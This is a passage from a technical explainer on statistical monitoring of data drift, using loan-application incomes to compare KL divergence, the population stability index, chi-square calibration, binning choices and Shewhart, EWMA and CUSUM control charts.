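| 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.095 | 0.0210 | 0.0019 |
| 5 (highest) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.182 | 0.0438 | 0.0073 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | | 0.0101 | 0.0202 |

Individual terms can be negative, but the sum never is, and it equals zero only if the two distributions are identical.

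KL divergence also measures how much worse a forecast is when it uses the reference shares instead of the current ones. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability for each income band before an application arrives. The forecast's log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the band that occurs. A forecaster who still uses the reference shares has an average loss of 1.60944 nats per application, while one who uses this week's shares has an average loss of 1.59938. The difference, 0.01006 nats, is KL(current, reference). It applies to predictions of income, so it doesn't measure how much worse the bank's default predictions have become.

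A small change can be strong evidence when there are many applications. The same number means that this week's shares make each application about 1% more probable, on average, than the reference shares do. Over 2,000 applications, that factor multiplies to about 540 million. Part of this comes from fitting the new shares to the same applications, so the bank needs to allow for chance before it treats the figure as proof of drift.

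### The two directions

The value of KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. For the loan data, the reverse divergence, KL(reference, current), is 0.0102, almost the same as the forward one. The two values differ more when a rare category becomes common or a common one becomes rare. If a category grows from 0.1% of cases to 5%, KL(current, reference) is 0.148 and KL(reference, current) is only 0.046. If the category shrinks from 5% to 0.1%, the two values swap.

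The choice of direction therefore depends on what the operator most wants to notice. Putting the current data first makes the divergence more sensitive to cases that were rare in training, which are usually the ones the model had the least data to learn from. Putting the training data first gives more weight to groups that have disappeared, which may matter to a lender that has lost a source of applicants. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, recommends putting the current data first by default, because this order matches the likelihood-ratio test, a standard test for a difference between two sets of shares, and because the operator wants to know whether the population has moved away from the training data.

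Adding the two directions removes the choice. The sum is the population stability index:

PSI = KL(current, reference) + KL(reference, current) = Σ (p − q) · ln(p/q).

Statisticians call the PSI the Jeffreys divergence. Each term is zero or positive, because p − q and ln(p/q) always have the same sign, so an analyst can see what share of the total each band contributes. For the bank, the lowest and highest bands together account for 80% of the total of 0.020.

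### The bands of 0.10 and 0.25

The credit industry usually treats a PSI below 0.10 as little change, one between 0.10 and 0.25 as moderate change and one above 0.25 as significant change. The bank's PSI of 0.020 is well below 0.10. For it to reach 0.10 with the same pattern of change, the share of applicants in the lowest income band would have to fall from 20% to about 11%, and the share in the highest would have to rise to 29%. For a PSI of 0.25, those shares would have to be about 7% and 33%.

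Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the bands to Edward Lewis's *Introduction to Credit Scoring* (1994), the earliest source they found for the PSI. In Lewis's example about the distribution of credit scores, the lender needed to do nothing below 0.10, should investigate between 0.10 and 0.25, and might have to rebuild the model above 0.25. Lewis did not connect these values to a sample size, a number of bins or a particular loss of accuracy. In the doctoral thesis *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, Yurdakul (2018) notes that users apply the bands without reference to the rates of false alarms or missed changes.

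The thresholds have nonetheless spread far beyond credit scores. Alibaba Cloud's *Population Stability Index*, the documentation for a general machine-learning tool, gives the same thresholds for any variable. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, starts its top band at 0.2 instead of 0.25.

The bands can be judged by translating them into shifts in an input's mean. If the mean of a normally distributed input moves by δ standard deviations and the spread stays the same, KL divergence is δ²/2 in either direction and the PSI is δ². Without binning, a PSI of 0.10 therefore means a shift of 0.32 standard deviations, and 0.25 means a shift of 0.5. The bank's Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can detect a shift of about 0.08. The bands are much less sensitive, which may be sensible for deciding whether to rebuild a model, but their derivation doesn't show that the bank's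 predictions of default remain sound up to a shift of 0.32.

The PSI grows with the square of the shift, so if it rises from 0.02 to 0.08, the shift in incomes has roughly doubled, not quadrupled.

### Turning the measure into a test

KL divergence and the PSI measure how much two distributions differ, but neither includes a rule for raising an alarm. One rule is a fixed cut-off. Another is to calculate how large the PSI would get by chance if nothing had changed, and to set the threshold just above that.

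The calculation starts from an approximation. When p is close to q, ln(p/q) is about (p − q)/q, so

PSI ≈ Σ (p − q)²/q,

and KL divergence is about half as large. Let n be the size of the reference sample and m the size of the current window, as before. If both samples come from the same population, p − q for one band has variance q(1 − q)(1/n + 1/m). Dividing by q and adding up over B bins gives an expected PSI of (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m). Multiplying by nm/(n + m) removes the sample sizes, and for large samples the results follow a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom:

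2 · nm/(n + m) · KL → χ² with B − 1 degrees of freedom,

nm/(n + m) · PSI → χ² with B − 1 degrees of freedom.

*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) presents a statistical test based on the PSI as the first of its kind, but the result is much older. Potgieter and colleagues point to chapter 6 of Kullback's *Information Theory and Statistics*, and Ba credits the two-sample version for the PSI to Yurdakul and Naranjo.

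For the bank, nm/(n + m) is 1,923, so the PSI statistic is 38.9. Five bins give four degrees of freedom, and the critical value for a 5% false alarm rate is 9.49. The test therefore rejects the hypothesis of no change by a wide margin, as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test did. The critical value corresponds to a PSI of about 0.005 (9.49/1,923), a twentieth of the industry's lower cut-off. Bin shares of 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22%, instead of 20% each, would be enough to reach the critical value.

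| Applications in the window | PSI | PSI statistic | PSI needed for a 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.020 | 4.0 | 0.048 |
| 2,000 | 0.020 | 38.9 | 0.0049 |
| 20,000 | 0.020 | 289 | 0.0007 |

The same week of data therefore passes the industry's rule and fails the calibrated test. Both results can be correct, because a real change can be small. With calibration, however, the threshold again shrinks as the window grows, so the PSI loses the property that made it attractive. A calibrated PSI is essentially a chi-square test and likewise tends to flag trivial differences in large samples.

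Ba suggests reporting the divergence with a confidence interval alongside the test. For the loan data, Ba's formula gives a 95% interval of 0.004 to 0.016 nats for KL(current, reference), or roughly 0.008 to 0.033 on the PSI scale. The whole PSI interval lies above zero and far below 0.10, so the bank can be confident that incomes have changed and that the change is small by the industry's standard. A p-value alone, or a PSI of 0.020 alone, would not support both conclusions.

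Ba also offers a scale for KL divergence, in which values under 0.01 nats are negligible, 0.01 to 0.05 are small and more than 0.20 are large. The bank's change barely reaches the small range. These limits are also rules of thumb, no more closely tied to a model's accuracy than Lewis's bands.

### The wrong scaling factor

Some formulas for the PSI test multiply PSI by m instead of nm/(n + m). That is correct if the reference distribution is known exactly, because then only the current window contributes noise. If the reference is itself a sample, multiplying by m leaves out the reference's noise and produces too many alarms.

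Ba measured the effect by drawing 10,000 pairs of samples from a single five-category distribution and testing each pair at the 5% level.

| Size of each sample | False alarms, correct scaling | False alarms, multiplying by m |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.8% | 33.4% |
| 500 | 5.1% | 31.8% |
| 1,000 | 5.0% | 31.6% |

With two samples of equal size, nm/(n + m) is m/2, so multiplying by m doubles the statistic. The theoretical false alarm rate is then 31.5%, close to the simulated results. The mistake matters most when an operator compares this week with last week. The bank's reference sample is 25 times as large as its window, so multiplying by m would raise its false alarm rate only from 5% to about 5.8%.

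The opposite mistake makes the test too lenient. Potgieter and colleagues examined anonymised portfolios from a large South African financial company, including one very like the loan example, with 2,000 borrowers in ten categories and a PSI of 0.020. This portfolio was green under the industry bands, amber under a calibrated PSI test (a p-value between 1% and 10%), and red under a discrete Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. But the calibrated threshold was calculated as if the reference sample also had only 2,000 cases, although the rest of the analysis treated the reference shares as known exactly. If the shares are treated as known exactly, the 1% threshold falls from 0.022 to 0.011, and the calibrated PSI result is red as well.

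### How large a window to collect

The size of the change that matters also determines how much data the bank needs. Let D_KL be the KL divergence the operator wants to detect, with the reference sample first. Ba's formula for the smallest adequate window is

m ≥ c² · n · V₂ / (n · D_KL² − c² · V₁).

V₁ is the variance of ln(q/p) across the reference distribution, and V₂ is the variance of q/p across the current one. The constant c depends on the significance level and the desired power, and is 3.24 for a 5% level and 90% power. If the denominator is zero or negative, the reference sample is too small and no window will be large enough.

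Ba applies the formula to a banking chatbot that sorts customers' requests into five types. Between two weeks of 5,000 requests each, balance enquiries rose from 25% to 33%. The PSI was 0.036, which counts as little change under the industry bands, but the PSI statistic was 90.5, well above the critical value of 9.49. Under the formula, detecting a slightly smaller drift of 0.015 nats with 90% power requires 2,418 requests a week.

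This figure is higher than a simple alarm requires, because the formula makes the window large enough for the confidence interval around the divergence to exclude zero. That is a stricter condition than rejecting the hypothesis of no change with the chi-square test. The standard power calculation for that test gives about 570 requests here and about 775 applications for the bank's shift in incomes. A team that only wants to know whether something has changed can use the chi-square figure, while one that wants a usable estimate of the size of the change should plan for the formula's larger figure.

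### Testing for more than a tolerable change

Potgieter and colleagues try to combine the two rules by building a tolerance into the null hypothesis. They assume that no category's share has moved by more than a chosen amount, δ, so an alarm requires evidence of a larger movement. Their measure of the change, Σ (p − q)²/q, is the approximation to the PSI used above, and equals 0.020 for the loan data.

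If the bank tolerates a movement of up to five percentage points in any income band, the chi-square distribution has to allow for the largest change permitted, which raises the threshold for a 5% test to about 0.07. The week of 2,000 applications then passes. If default rates within the bands stay fixed, the overall default rate can't move by more than the tolerance times the sum of those rates. With rates of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2%, that limit is 1.5 percentage points.

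Potgieter and colleagues recommend tying δ to the sample size, and in their bank examples they set it at 0.7 standard errors of a category's share. For the bank's 2,000 applications, this is only 0.6 percentage points. This undoes much of the benefit, because δ then shrinks as fast as the noise. With five equal categories, their threshold for rebuilding a model equals that of an ordinary chi-square test at the 1.2% level, whatever the window size. If the bank derived δ from its own tolerance for error, it would avoid this problem and have a firmer basis for judging the size of a change than the cutoffs of 0.10 and 0.25.

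Their results do support using the chi-square form in small samples. With five categories, the mean of the scaled PSI differed from its theoretical value by up to 8%, and the variance by up to 30%. The chi-square form had a stable mean even in the smallest samples they tried, and a stable variance from about 50 cases. Separately, chance alone can push the PSI past 0.25 in such small batches, which makes the fixed bands a problem there.

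### Choosing the bins

The bank has to sort exact incomes into bins before it can use these formulas, and the choice of bins can decide the result. Suppose the share of applicants below the reference sample's first percentile doubles from 1% to 2%, the lower-tail change that the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test missed, and the other applicants keep the same relative distribution. With the five income bands, the PSI statistic is about 0.8, far below the critical value of 9.49. With just two bins, divided at the first percentile, the statistic is 13.5 and the critical value is 3.84, so the test raises an alarm. But the bank has to decide in advance to give the lowest 1% its own bin.

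Merging bins cannot increase KL divergence, because it hides any movement of data between them. According to the blog post *Kullback and Leibler* (2014), the 1951 paper ends with an example of this kind of loss, about how best to summarise four categories when some information must be discarded.

Very fine bins are not a solution, because each extra bin adds noise. If nothing has changed, the bank's expected PSI is 0.002 with five bins, 0.010 with 20 and 0.051 with 100, so a fixed cut-off of 0.10 is easier to exceed by chance when there are more bins. The calibrated test adjusts for the number of bins, but adding bins spreads its power over more kinds of change. Ba advises having at least five expected cases in each bin. *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* notes that users often choose 10 or 20 bins without much justification.

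Tom (2022) objects in *Measures Of Population Stability and Instability* that the PSI also ignores the order of the bins. If this week's shares were 16, 24, 18, 22 and 20%, the PSI would still be 0.020, although the largest cumulative gap would fall from 0.06 to 0.04. A move from the lowest income band to the next can count as much as a move to the highest. Ignoring order is an advantage over Kolmogorov-Smirnov for loan purposes, which have no natural order, but it discards useful information about incomes. Tom proposes a version for numeric data that needs no bins, but according to Ba it has no calibrated threshold.

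### Empty bins

Suppose the bank begins to offer a new type of loan, and 10 of this week's 2,000 applications are for it. The reference sample contains none, so ln(p/q) requires division by zero, and both KL(current, reference) and the PSI are infinite. If instead an old loan type attracts no applications this week, KL(current, reference) stays finite because p · ln(p/q) tends to zero as p does, but KL(reference, current) and the PSI are infinite. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes the same problem for any category that appears in only one of the two samples.

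The problem can be common with automatic binning. *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* compared 1,000 values from a normal distribution with 50, 100 or 1,000 values from normal distributions whose means had moved by up to 2.5 standard deviations. A standard software routine chose the bins. The PSI was finite in only 4 of the 1,800 simulations.

The usual remedies are to merge bins or to smooth the shares by adding a small amount to each. *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* introduces the Unstable Population Indicator (UPI), which uses smoothing. It takes the equivalent of one extra case in the two samples combined, spreads it evenly over the bins, and adds the result to both shares inside the logarithm. This makes almost no difference in large bins.

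In empty bins, however, the result depends largely on the size of the added amount. If the bank has six loan types including the new one, the 10 new applications add about 0.04 to the UPI, twice the PSI for the whole shift in incomes. An analyst who replaced the empty share with 0.0001 would get about 0.02. The UPI is always finite and treats both samples alike, but its value for a new category is partly a convention. A separate alert for categories new to the model would be more informative.

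The UPI is not a true distance metric, although the paper also calls it one. Under a true metric, going from one distribution to another through a third can never give a smaller total than going directly. The PSI, which the UPI closely follows in large samples, breaks this rule. A normal input that moves by two standard deviations has a PSI of 4, but two separate moves of one standard deviation have a PSI of 1 each, for a total of 2.

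Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids empty bins without smoothing. It compares each sample with an equal mixture of the two and averages the results:

JS = ½ · KL(current, mixture) + ½ · KL(reference, mixture).

Any category that occurs in either sample also occurs in the mixture, so the logarithms stay finite. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS) cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. For the income bands it is 0.0025, about an eighth of the PSI, so the industry's PSI cut-offs of 0.10 and 0.25 do not apply to it. When the reference distribution is known exactly, 8m · JS follows the same chi-square distribution as the PSI statistic. With two samples, nm/(n + m) takes the place of m, for the reason given earlier, and the bank's statistic is again about 38.9.

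*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* treats the upper limit on Jensen-Shannon divergence as a trade-off. A single small bin can dominate the PSI and cause a false alarm. This is less likely with Jensen-Shannon, but Jensen-Shannon is also less sensitive to population shifts. Ba shows that for small changes all of these measures reduce to nearly the same chi-square statistic, so the loss of sensitivity disappears once each measure has its own calibrated threshold. Ba recommends Jensen-Shannon where there are small categories and KL divergence otherwise.

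### What KL divergence implies about the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, D, and KL divergence are related through a third measure, the total variation distance. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, or equivalently the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any set of outcomes. D considers only sets of the form "income at or below x", so it can't be larger. Pinsker's inequality supplies the other half of the relation:

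D ≤ total variation ≤ √(KL/2).

All three must use the same bins. For the bank, the values are 0.06, 0.06 and 0.071. D equals the total variation here because the lower bands all lost applicants or stayed level while the higher bands gained.

If the PSI is below 0.10, the industry's lowest band, at least one of the two KL divergences is below 0.05. By the inequality, D is then at most about 0.16, which is five times the gap at which the bank's Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raises an alarm.

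An alarm at D = 0.031 implies only that the KL divergence is at least about 0.002. A small D places no upper limit on KL divergence. If 10 of the bank's 2,000 applicants had incomes in a band that was empty in the reference sample, and the rest followed the reference distribution, D would be at most 0.005 but KL(current, reference) would be infinite.

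## The case for charting drift against control limits

The calibrated thresholds for D and KL divergence both assume that every ordinary week draws its applicants from the same population. But paydays, public holidays and advertising campaigns make a bank's applicants differ from one ordinary week to the next by more than chance would explain. Statistical process control, a family of methods that began in industry with Walter Shewhart's control chart of 1924, accounts for this variation. The user measures how much a statistic varies while a process runs normally, and the chart raises an alarm only when a new value falls outside that range.

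Suppose the lowest income band holds 20% of applicants on average, but the true share varies between ordinary weeks with a standard deviation of one percentage point. With 2,000 applications a week, chance adds a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. A test at the 5% level allows only for chance, so it raises an alarm whenever the share is more than 1.8 points away from 20%. If the variation is roughly normal, that happens in about 19% of ordinary weeks. With 20,000 applications a week, an alarm occurs in 59% of them. The population did differ a little in those weeks, so the alarms are not strictly false, but the bank sees such differences all the time and has no reason to act on them.

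A limit at three standard deviations of the total variation would be 4.0 points for windows of 2,000 applications and 3.1 points for windows of 20,000. It would never fall below 3 points, however large the windows became. Control limits therefore avoid the main weakness of a p-value in large samples. They also come from the bank's own data, unlike the PSI cut-offs of 0.10 and 0.25.

### Setting up a chart of weekly D

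Process control has two phases. In Phase I, analysts look back at past data, check that the process was stable and estimate the limits. In Phase II, they compare new data with those limits. *Phase I Distribution-Free Control Charts for Individual Observations Using Runs and Patterns* (2025) stresses that the success of Phase II depends on Phase I, since a fault in the historical data carries over into the limits. For the bank, the procedure could look like this:

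1. Choose about 50 past weeks that seem to have been normal and are not part of the reference sample. Weeks that helped to form the reference sample resemble it too closely and give values of D that are too small.
2. Calculate D between each of these weeks and the reference sample.
3. Plot the values in order and investigate any that stand out. Remove a week only if there is a known cause, such as a broken data feed. Removing high values just because they are high would make the limit too strict.
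4. Set an upper limit, for example the average plus three standard deviations. A small D is no cause for concern, so the chart needs no lower limit.
5. Plot D for each new week and raise an alarm if it is above the limit.

If the 50 weeks had an average D of 0.028 and a standard deviation of 0.009, the limit would be 0.055. This week's D of 0.06 would raise an alarm, as it did with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. A week with a D between 0.031, the test's critical value, and 0.055 would raise an alarm with the test but not with the control limit. With this average and spread, about a third of the bank's ordinary weeks would have a D above 0.031. The procedure for KL divergence is the same.

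The chart needs an adjustment when window sizes differ. In a holiday week with only 800 applications, chance alone produces larger gaps, and the test's critical value rises from 0.031 to 0.048. The bank can allow for this by charting √(nm/(n+m)) · D instead of D. It can also chart the p-value, as *Statistical process control via p-values* (Nguyen and Wang, 2026) does for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The p-value adjusts for window size, but a fixed cut-off such as 5% still doesn't account for the ordinary variation between weeks.

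### Average run length

Because monitoring repeats the test, practitioners describe a chart by its average run length, the average number of checks up to and including the first alarm. Suppose nothing has changed, the checks are independent, and each has a probability α of a false alarm. The first alarm then comes at check t with probability (1 − α)^(t−1) · α, so the average run length is 1/α. At the 5% level, the bank's weekly checks would produce a false alarm every 20 weeks on average. A normally distributed value lies more than three standard deviations from its mean with probability 0.27%, so limits set there would raise the average to about 370 weeks, or seven years.

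Even when false alarms are 370 weeks apart on average, there is a 13% chance of one in the first year. With weekly tests at the 5% level, the chance is 93%.

Nguyen and Wang prove lower bounds on the average run length that don't require the checks to be independent. The bound is 1/α if each p-value remains valid whatever happened in earlier checks. Under any form of dependence, it is (1 + 1/α)/2, which is 10.5 weeks at the 5% level and about 186 weeks at 0.27%.

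The three-standard-deviation rule gives more false alarms for D and KL divergence than for a normally distributed statistic, because both have a long upper tail. If all variation were due to chance, the bank's D would exceed the upper limit in about 0.9% of weeks and its five-band KL divergence in about 1.4%, compared with 0.13% for a normal statistic. The average run lengths would be roughly 116 weeks for D, 71 for KL divergence and 741 for the normal statistic. An analyst who wants a particular average run length should therefore take the limit from the statistic's own distribution, or transform the statistic to make it closer to normal.

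### Shewhart, EWMA and CUSUM charts

The chart described above is a Shewhart chart, in which each week is compared with the limit separately. It responds quickly to a large, sudden change, but a small change can last for months without any week exceeding the limit. Two later designs combine evidence from several weeks.

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart, which Roberts introduced in 1959, plots a running average that gives recent weeks more weight:

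W_t = λ · Y_t + (1 − λ) · W_(t−1),

where Y_t is this week's statistic and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.2, the running average eventually has one third of the standard deviation of a single week. A limit three of its own standard deviations above the mean is therefore only one weekly standard deviation above it. With λ = 1, the chart is a Shewhart chart.

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which Page introduced in 1954, adds up the amounts by which the statistic exceeds its normal average μ plus an allowance k:

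S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + Y_t − μ − k).

It raises an alarm when S_t reaches a threshold h. Common choices are half a standard deviation for k and four standard deviations for h. For the bank's D, that means k = 0.0045 and h = 0.036. If a lasting change raised D from 0.028 to 0.037, the sum would grow by an average of 0.0045 a week and reach the threshold after about eight weeks. On the Shewhart chart, a typical value of 0.037 would remain far below the limit of 0.055.

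The next table compares two charts that signal only increases. The Shewhart limit is set so that both charts have the same average run length when nothing has changed. The figures assume independent, normally distributed weekly values.

| Lasting increase, in weekly standard deviations | Shewhart, average weeks to alarm | CUSUM, average weeks to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change) | 336 | 336 |
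| 0.5 | 82 | 27 |
| 1 | 25 | 8 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

The CUSUM chart detects small changes about three times as fast as a Shewhart chart and is only slightly slower for very large ones. A well-chosen EWMA chart performs much like a CUSUM. Shewhart charts are still useful in Phase I because patterns on them can suggest why a process was unstable, according to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*. Some teams run a Shewhart and a CUSUM chart side by side, but this raises more false alarms than either chart alone unless they widen the limits.

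### Why 50 past weeks are too few

An average run length of 370 weeks requires a limit at the 99.73% quantile, the value that an ordinary week has a 1 in 370 chance of exceeding. The highest of the bank's 50 past weeks has only a 13% chance of exceeding this quantile, so the correct limit is usually above everything the bank has observed. To be 95% sure that the highest past week reaches this quantile, the bank would need about 1,100 weeks of stable data, or 21 years.

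The bank can fill the gap by assuming a normal distribution, which requires estimating only a mean and a standard deviation. But an estimate of the standard deviation from 50 values is typically wrong by about 10%. Limits meant to be three standard deviations from the mean could then easily be at 2.7 or 3.3, which would change the average run length from 370 to 144 or 1,034.

Quesenberry (1992), in *On the Sample Size Problem for X and X Shewhart Control Charts*, measured this effect by simulation. When 50 normal values were used to estimate the limits of a chart for single measurements, the average run length was 1,106, with a standard deviation of 8,923. With known limits, both would be about 370. The longer average is misleading because a few charts with very wide limits hardly ever raise an alarm, while charts with narrow limits raise many false alarms early. Quesenberry recommended at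 least 300 values, which would take almost six years to collect for a weekly chart.

Later work found that even this is not enough to make an individual chart reliable. *On the Design of Control Charts with Guaranteed Conditional Performance* (Does, Goedhart and Woodall, 2020) points out that two practitioners with different Phase I samples will get different limits, and that making their charts perform alike often takes thousands of observations. It recommends wider limits that guarantee a minimum average run length with high probability, such as 90% or 95%. The bank would then know that its own chart was unlikely to raise false alarms too often, whereas a guarantee about the average of all possible charts gives little assurance about any one of them.

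Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, calculate such limits with a bootstrap. The bank would estimate a distribution from its 50 weeks of data, treat it as the truth, and draw many artificial sets of 50 weeks from it. For each set, it would compare the limit an analyst would choose from that set with the limit actually needed under the estimated distribution. The bank would then raise its own limit by enough to cover the shortfall in, say, 90% of the sets. In the paper's simulations, this slowed the detection of real changes only modestly.

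The bootstrap still requires a model in this case. If the artificial weeks are copies of the 50 real ones, none can be higher than the highest real week, so the tail beyond it remains unknown. For Shewhart charts, Gandy and Kvaløy therefore mainly recommend drawing from a fitted distribution, such as a normal one. CUSUM charts depend less on single extreme values, and *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009) sets their limits by resampling the observed data directly. *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts* (2025) uses a bootstrap for charts that track the relation between inputs and outcome, and these charts require outcome data.

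The bank has to resample whole weeks to include the ordinary differences between them, which were the reason for using a chart. Drawing artificial weeks of 2,000 applications from the reference sample would reproduce only chance variation.

The amount of past data needed depends on the chart, the estimation method and the kind of guarantee. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle*, found no single minimum for all cases. They cite a correction by Albers and Kallenberg that needed about 40 observations, compared with an earlier recommendation of about 300 without correction, but only for one type of chart and normally distributed data. A bank with 50 weeks of data could also set a lower limit, at the 95% quantile. Two or three of its past weeks should lie above that value, so the bank can estimate it roughly,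 but it should expect a false alarm about every 20 weeks.

### Seasons and correlated weeks

If applicants in December differ from those in June, limits estimated from spring data will be too narrow for winter. A full year of data includes every season, but only once, so the bank can't tell a seasonal pattern from a one-off event. With several years of data, the bank could subtract the usual seasonal pattern before charting D, or compare each week with a reference sample from the same season. Otherwise the limits have to be wide enough for every season, which makes real changes harder to detect.

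Neighbouring weeks also tend to resemble each other, for example when an advertising campaign lasts a month. If the correlation between one week and the next is 0.5 and halves with each further week, 50 weeks estimate the average about as precisely as 17 independent weeks. Correlation can also make the limits too narrow. Quesenberry's charts for single measurements use a common method that estimates the standard deviation from the differences between successive values. With a correlation of 0.5, this estimate is too low, so limits meant to be three standard deviations from the mean are only 2.1 away. About one ordinary week in 30 would fall outside them, instead of one in 370.

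A Shewhart chart with correct limits tolerates correlation fairly well. Nguyen and Wang simulated a series with a correlation of 0.5 and charted it at the 5% level, using the true overall spread. The first false alarm came after 22.5 checks on average, close to the 20 expected for independent values. CUSUM and EWMA charts are more vulnerable because they add up successive deviations, so several high weeks in a row can look like a lasting shift. Overlapping windows create strong correlation by themselves. A rolling 14-day window checked daily shares 13 of its 14 days with the previous one.

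Using the same reference sample for every check also makes the results depend on each other. In another simulation, Nguyen and Wang repeatedly applied a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test with one reference sample of 20, 50 or 100 values and windows of similar size. At the 5% level, the first false alarm came after 68 to 86 checks on average. As in Quesenberry's simulation, some reference samples can raise the average by producing very long runs without a false alarm. The effect should be much weaker for the bank, whose reference sample is 25 times as large as its window.

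### Charts for any change in a distribution

Many control charts track a mean, but a monitor of income should also detect changes in spread or shape. In 2012, Ross and Adams introduced two charts that detect such changes without assuming a form for the distribution. One uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distribution curves. The other uses the Cramér-von Mises statistic, which combines the squared gaps along the whole length of the curves.

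Both charts test for a change point. After each new value, they split the data so far at every possible point, compare the values before and after each split, and keep the largest standardised difference. If that difference exceeds a threshold, the chart raises an alarm, and the split with the largest difference indicates when the change began. Ross and Adams calculated thresholds for chosen average run lengths, and the package cpm supplies them. The user doesn't need a large Phase I sample, but repeating so many comparisons takes a lot of computation.

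If the bank applied these charts to individual incomes, ordinary differences between weeks would again cause alarms, because the thresholds assume independent values from one unchanging distribution. It could instead chart each week's D with a distribution-free method. Such charts work for any statistic, as Does and colleagues note. The limits would then reflect the ordinary variation between weeks, but the bank would have only one observation a week.

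### A test on medical images

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (2024), Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, most of them at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), tested whether control charts could detect medical images that a model was not built for. Examples included CT scans from the wrong angle and bone X-rays sent to a model for chest X-rays. Simple measures such as average brightness could not separate these images, so the team used a neural network to turn each image into a list of numerical features. They measured how similar each list was to the average list for the training images, and set the control limits three standard deviations either side of the average similarity.

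For single images, the limits flagged 98% of the CT scans from the wrong angle, but also about 15% of the correct ones, compared with the 0.27% expected under a normal distribution. For chest X-rays, they flagged about 98% of the other image types and wrongly flagged about 1% of the X-rays. The results depended heavily on the features. With features from a network trained without labels, the limits flagged only 1.4% of the CT scans from the wrong angle.

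To test monitoring over time, Zamzmi and colleagues simulated 60 days with 100 images a day. In the CT simulation, up to 1% of the images were wrong during the first 30 days, and 3–5% after that. The chest X-ray simulation had a similar increase. They charted each day's average similarity.

| Simulation | Shewhart chart of daily averages | CUSUM chart |
|---|---|---|
| CT scans from the wrong angle | One alarm, on day 37 | Alarm after 2–4 days |
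| Other images among chest X-rays | No alarm | Alarm after 1–2 days |

The CUSUM delays cover four values of the allowance k, none of which produced a false alarm. In another test, which mixed children's chest X-rays with adults', the CUSUM chart detected the change quickly but raised several false alarms beforehand.

CUSUM's advantage fits the theory, but the comparison may exaggerate it. Zamzmi and colleagues describe limits based on the standard deviation of individual images. The average of 100 independent images has a tenth of that standard deviation, so if they applied the same limits to daily averages, the Shewhart chart's limits were ten times too wide. The false alarm results are also weak evidence, because 30 days without a false alarm are compatible with a rate of nearly one in ten days. A CT scan from the wrong angle is much easier to recognise than a gradual change in loan applicants.

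### Limits that follow the reference data

The open-source package popmon, developed at ING Bank, applies control limits to tables of data. Brugman, Sostak and colleagues (2022), in *popmon*, explain that it sorts each input into a histogram for every week or other period. It then calculates summary statistics, such as the mean, and comparisons with the reference data, including the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and the PSI. For each statistic x, it calculates

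pull = (x − average of x in the reference data) / standard deviation of x in the reference data.

By default, a pull of more than 4 in either direction gives a yellow alert, and one of more than 7 gives a red alert. Brugman and colleagues call these limits dynamic because they come from the reference data and change with it. This means nobody has to choose a threshold for each input. If the bank used its 50 past weeks to set the scale, this week's D of 0.06 would have a pull of 3.6 and remain green.

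Such wide limits make sense for a package that calculates many statistics at once, any of which could raise a false alarm. Brugman and colleagues acknowledge that the statistics are rarely normally distributed and usually have larger tails. They cite Chebyshev's inequality, by which at most 1/k² of a distribution's values can lie k or more standard deviations from its mean. For a pull of 4, that is at most one in 16, compared with about one in 16,000 for a normal distribution. The actual rate of false alarms could be almost anywhere between the two.

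Users can compare each period with a fixed external sample, the whole dataset, all earlier periods, or a rolling window, which defaults to the previous ten periods. A rolling window in effect re-estimates the control limits every week, which prevents repeated alarms about an expected trend, such as prices that rise with inflation. Like KSWIN, though, it can miss a slow drift. Ten periods also give imprecise limits, because a standard deviation estimated from ten independent values is typically wrong by about 24%. Brugman and colleagues recommend a fixed reference for a model already in use, because the model's performance depends on how closely new data resemble its training data.

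Brugman and colleagues tested popmon on eight artificial datasets and report that it identified the affected features and periods in all of them, but they give no false alarm rates. In one dataset, the relation between inputs and outcome changed gradually while the distribution of each input stayed the same. They detected this change by tracking the correlation between a model's predictions and the true outcomes, but the bank would have to wait a year to observe those outcomes.

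## The case for monitoring errors instead of inputs

Incomes, prices and seasons change all the time, so a sensitive test will often detect a difference between a bank's applicants and its reference sample. People who prefer to monitor errors argue that most of these differences need no response, because the predictions are still good. If this week's applicants have higher incomes but each income band still defaults at its old rate, the model's probabilities are as accurate as before. An alarm would take up analysts' time and might lead them to retrain a sound model. Comparing inputs would also fail to detect that the same kinds of applicants had become riskier.

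In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) divide shifts into harmful and benign. They consider this distinction more useful for alarms than whether P(X), P(Y) or P(Y|X) has changed. In one of their examples, the share of cases in one class falls from 70% to 30%, but the two classes look so different that the model still separates them well.

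Testing inputs for drift can produce many alarms. In *Interpretable Model Drift Detection*, Panda, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) ran a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each input of five real datasets, including electricity and weather records. The test signaled drift in every new window. Some of these alarms may have been justified, since nobody knows when the datasets drifted.

### Testing whether the loss has risen

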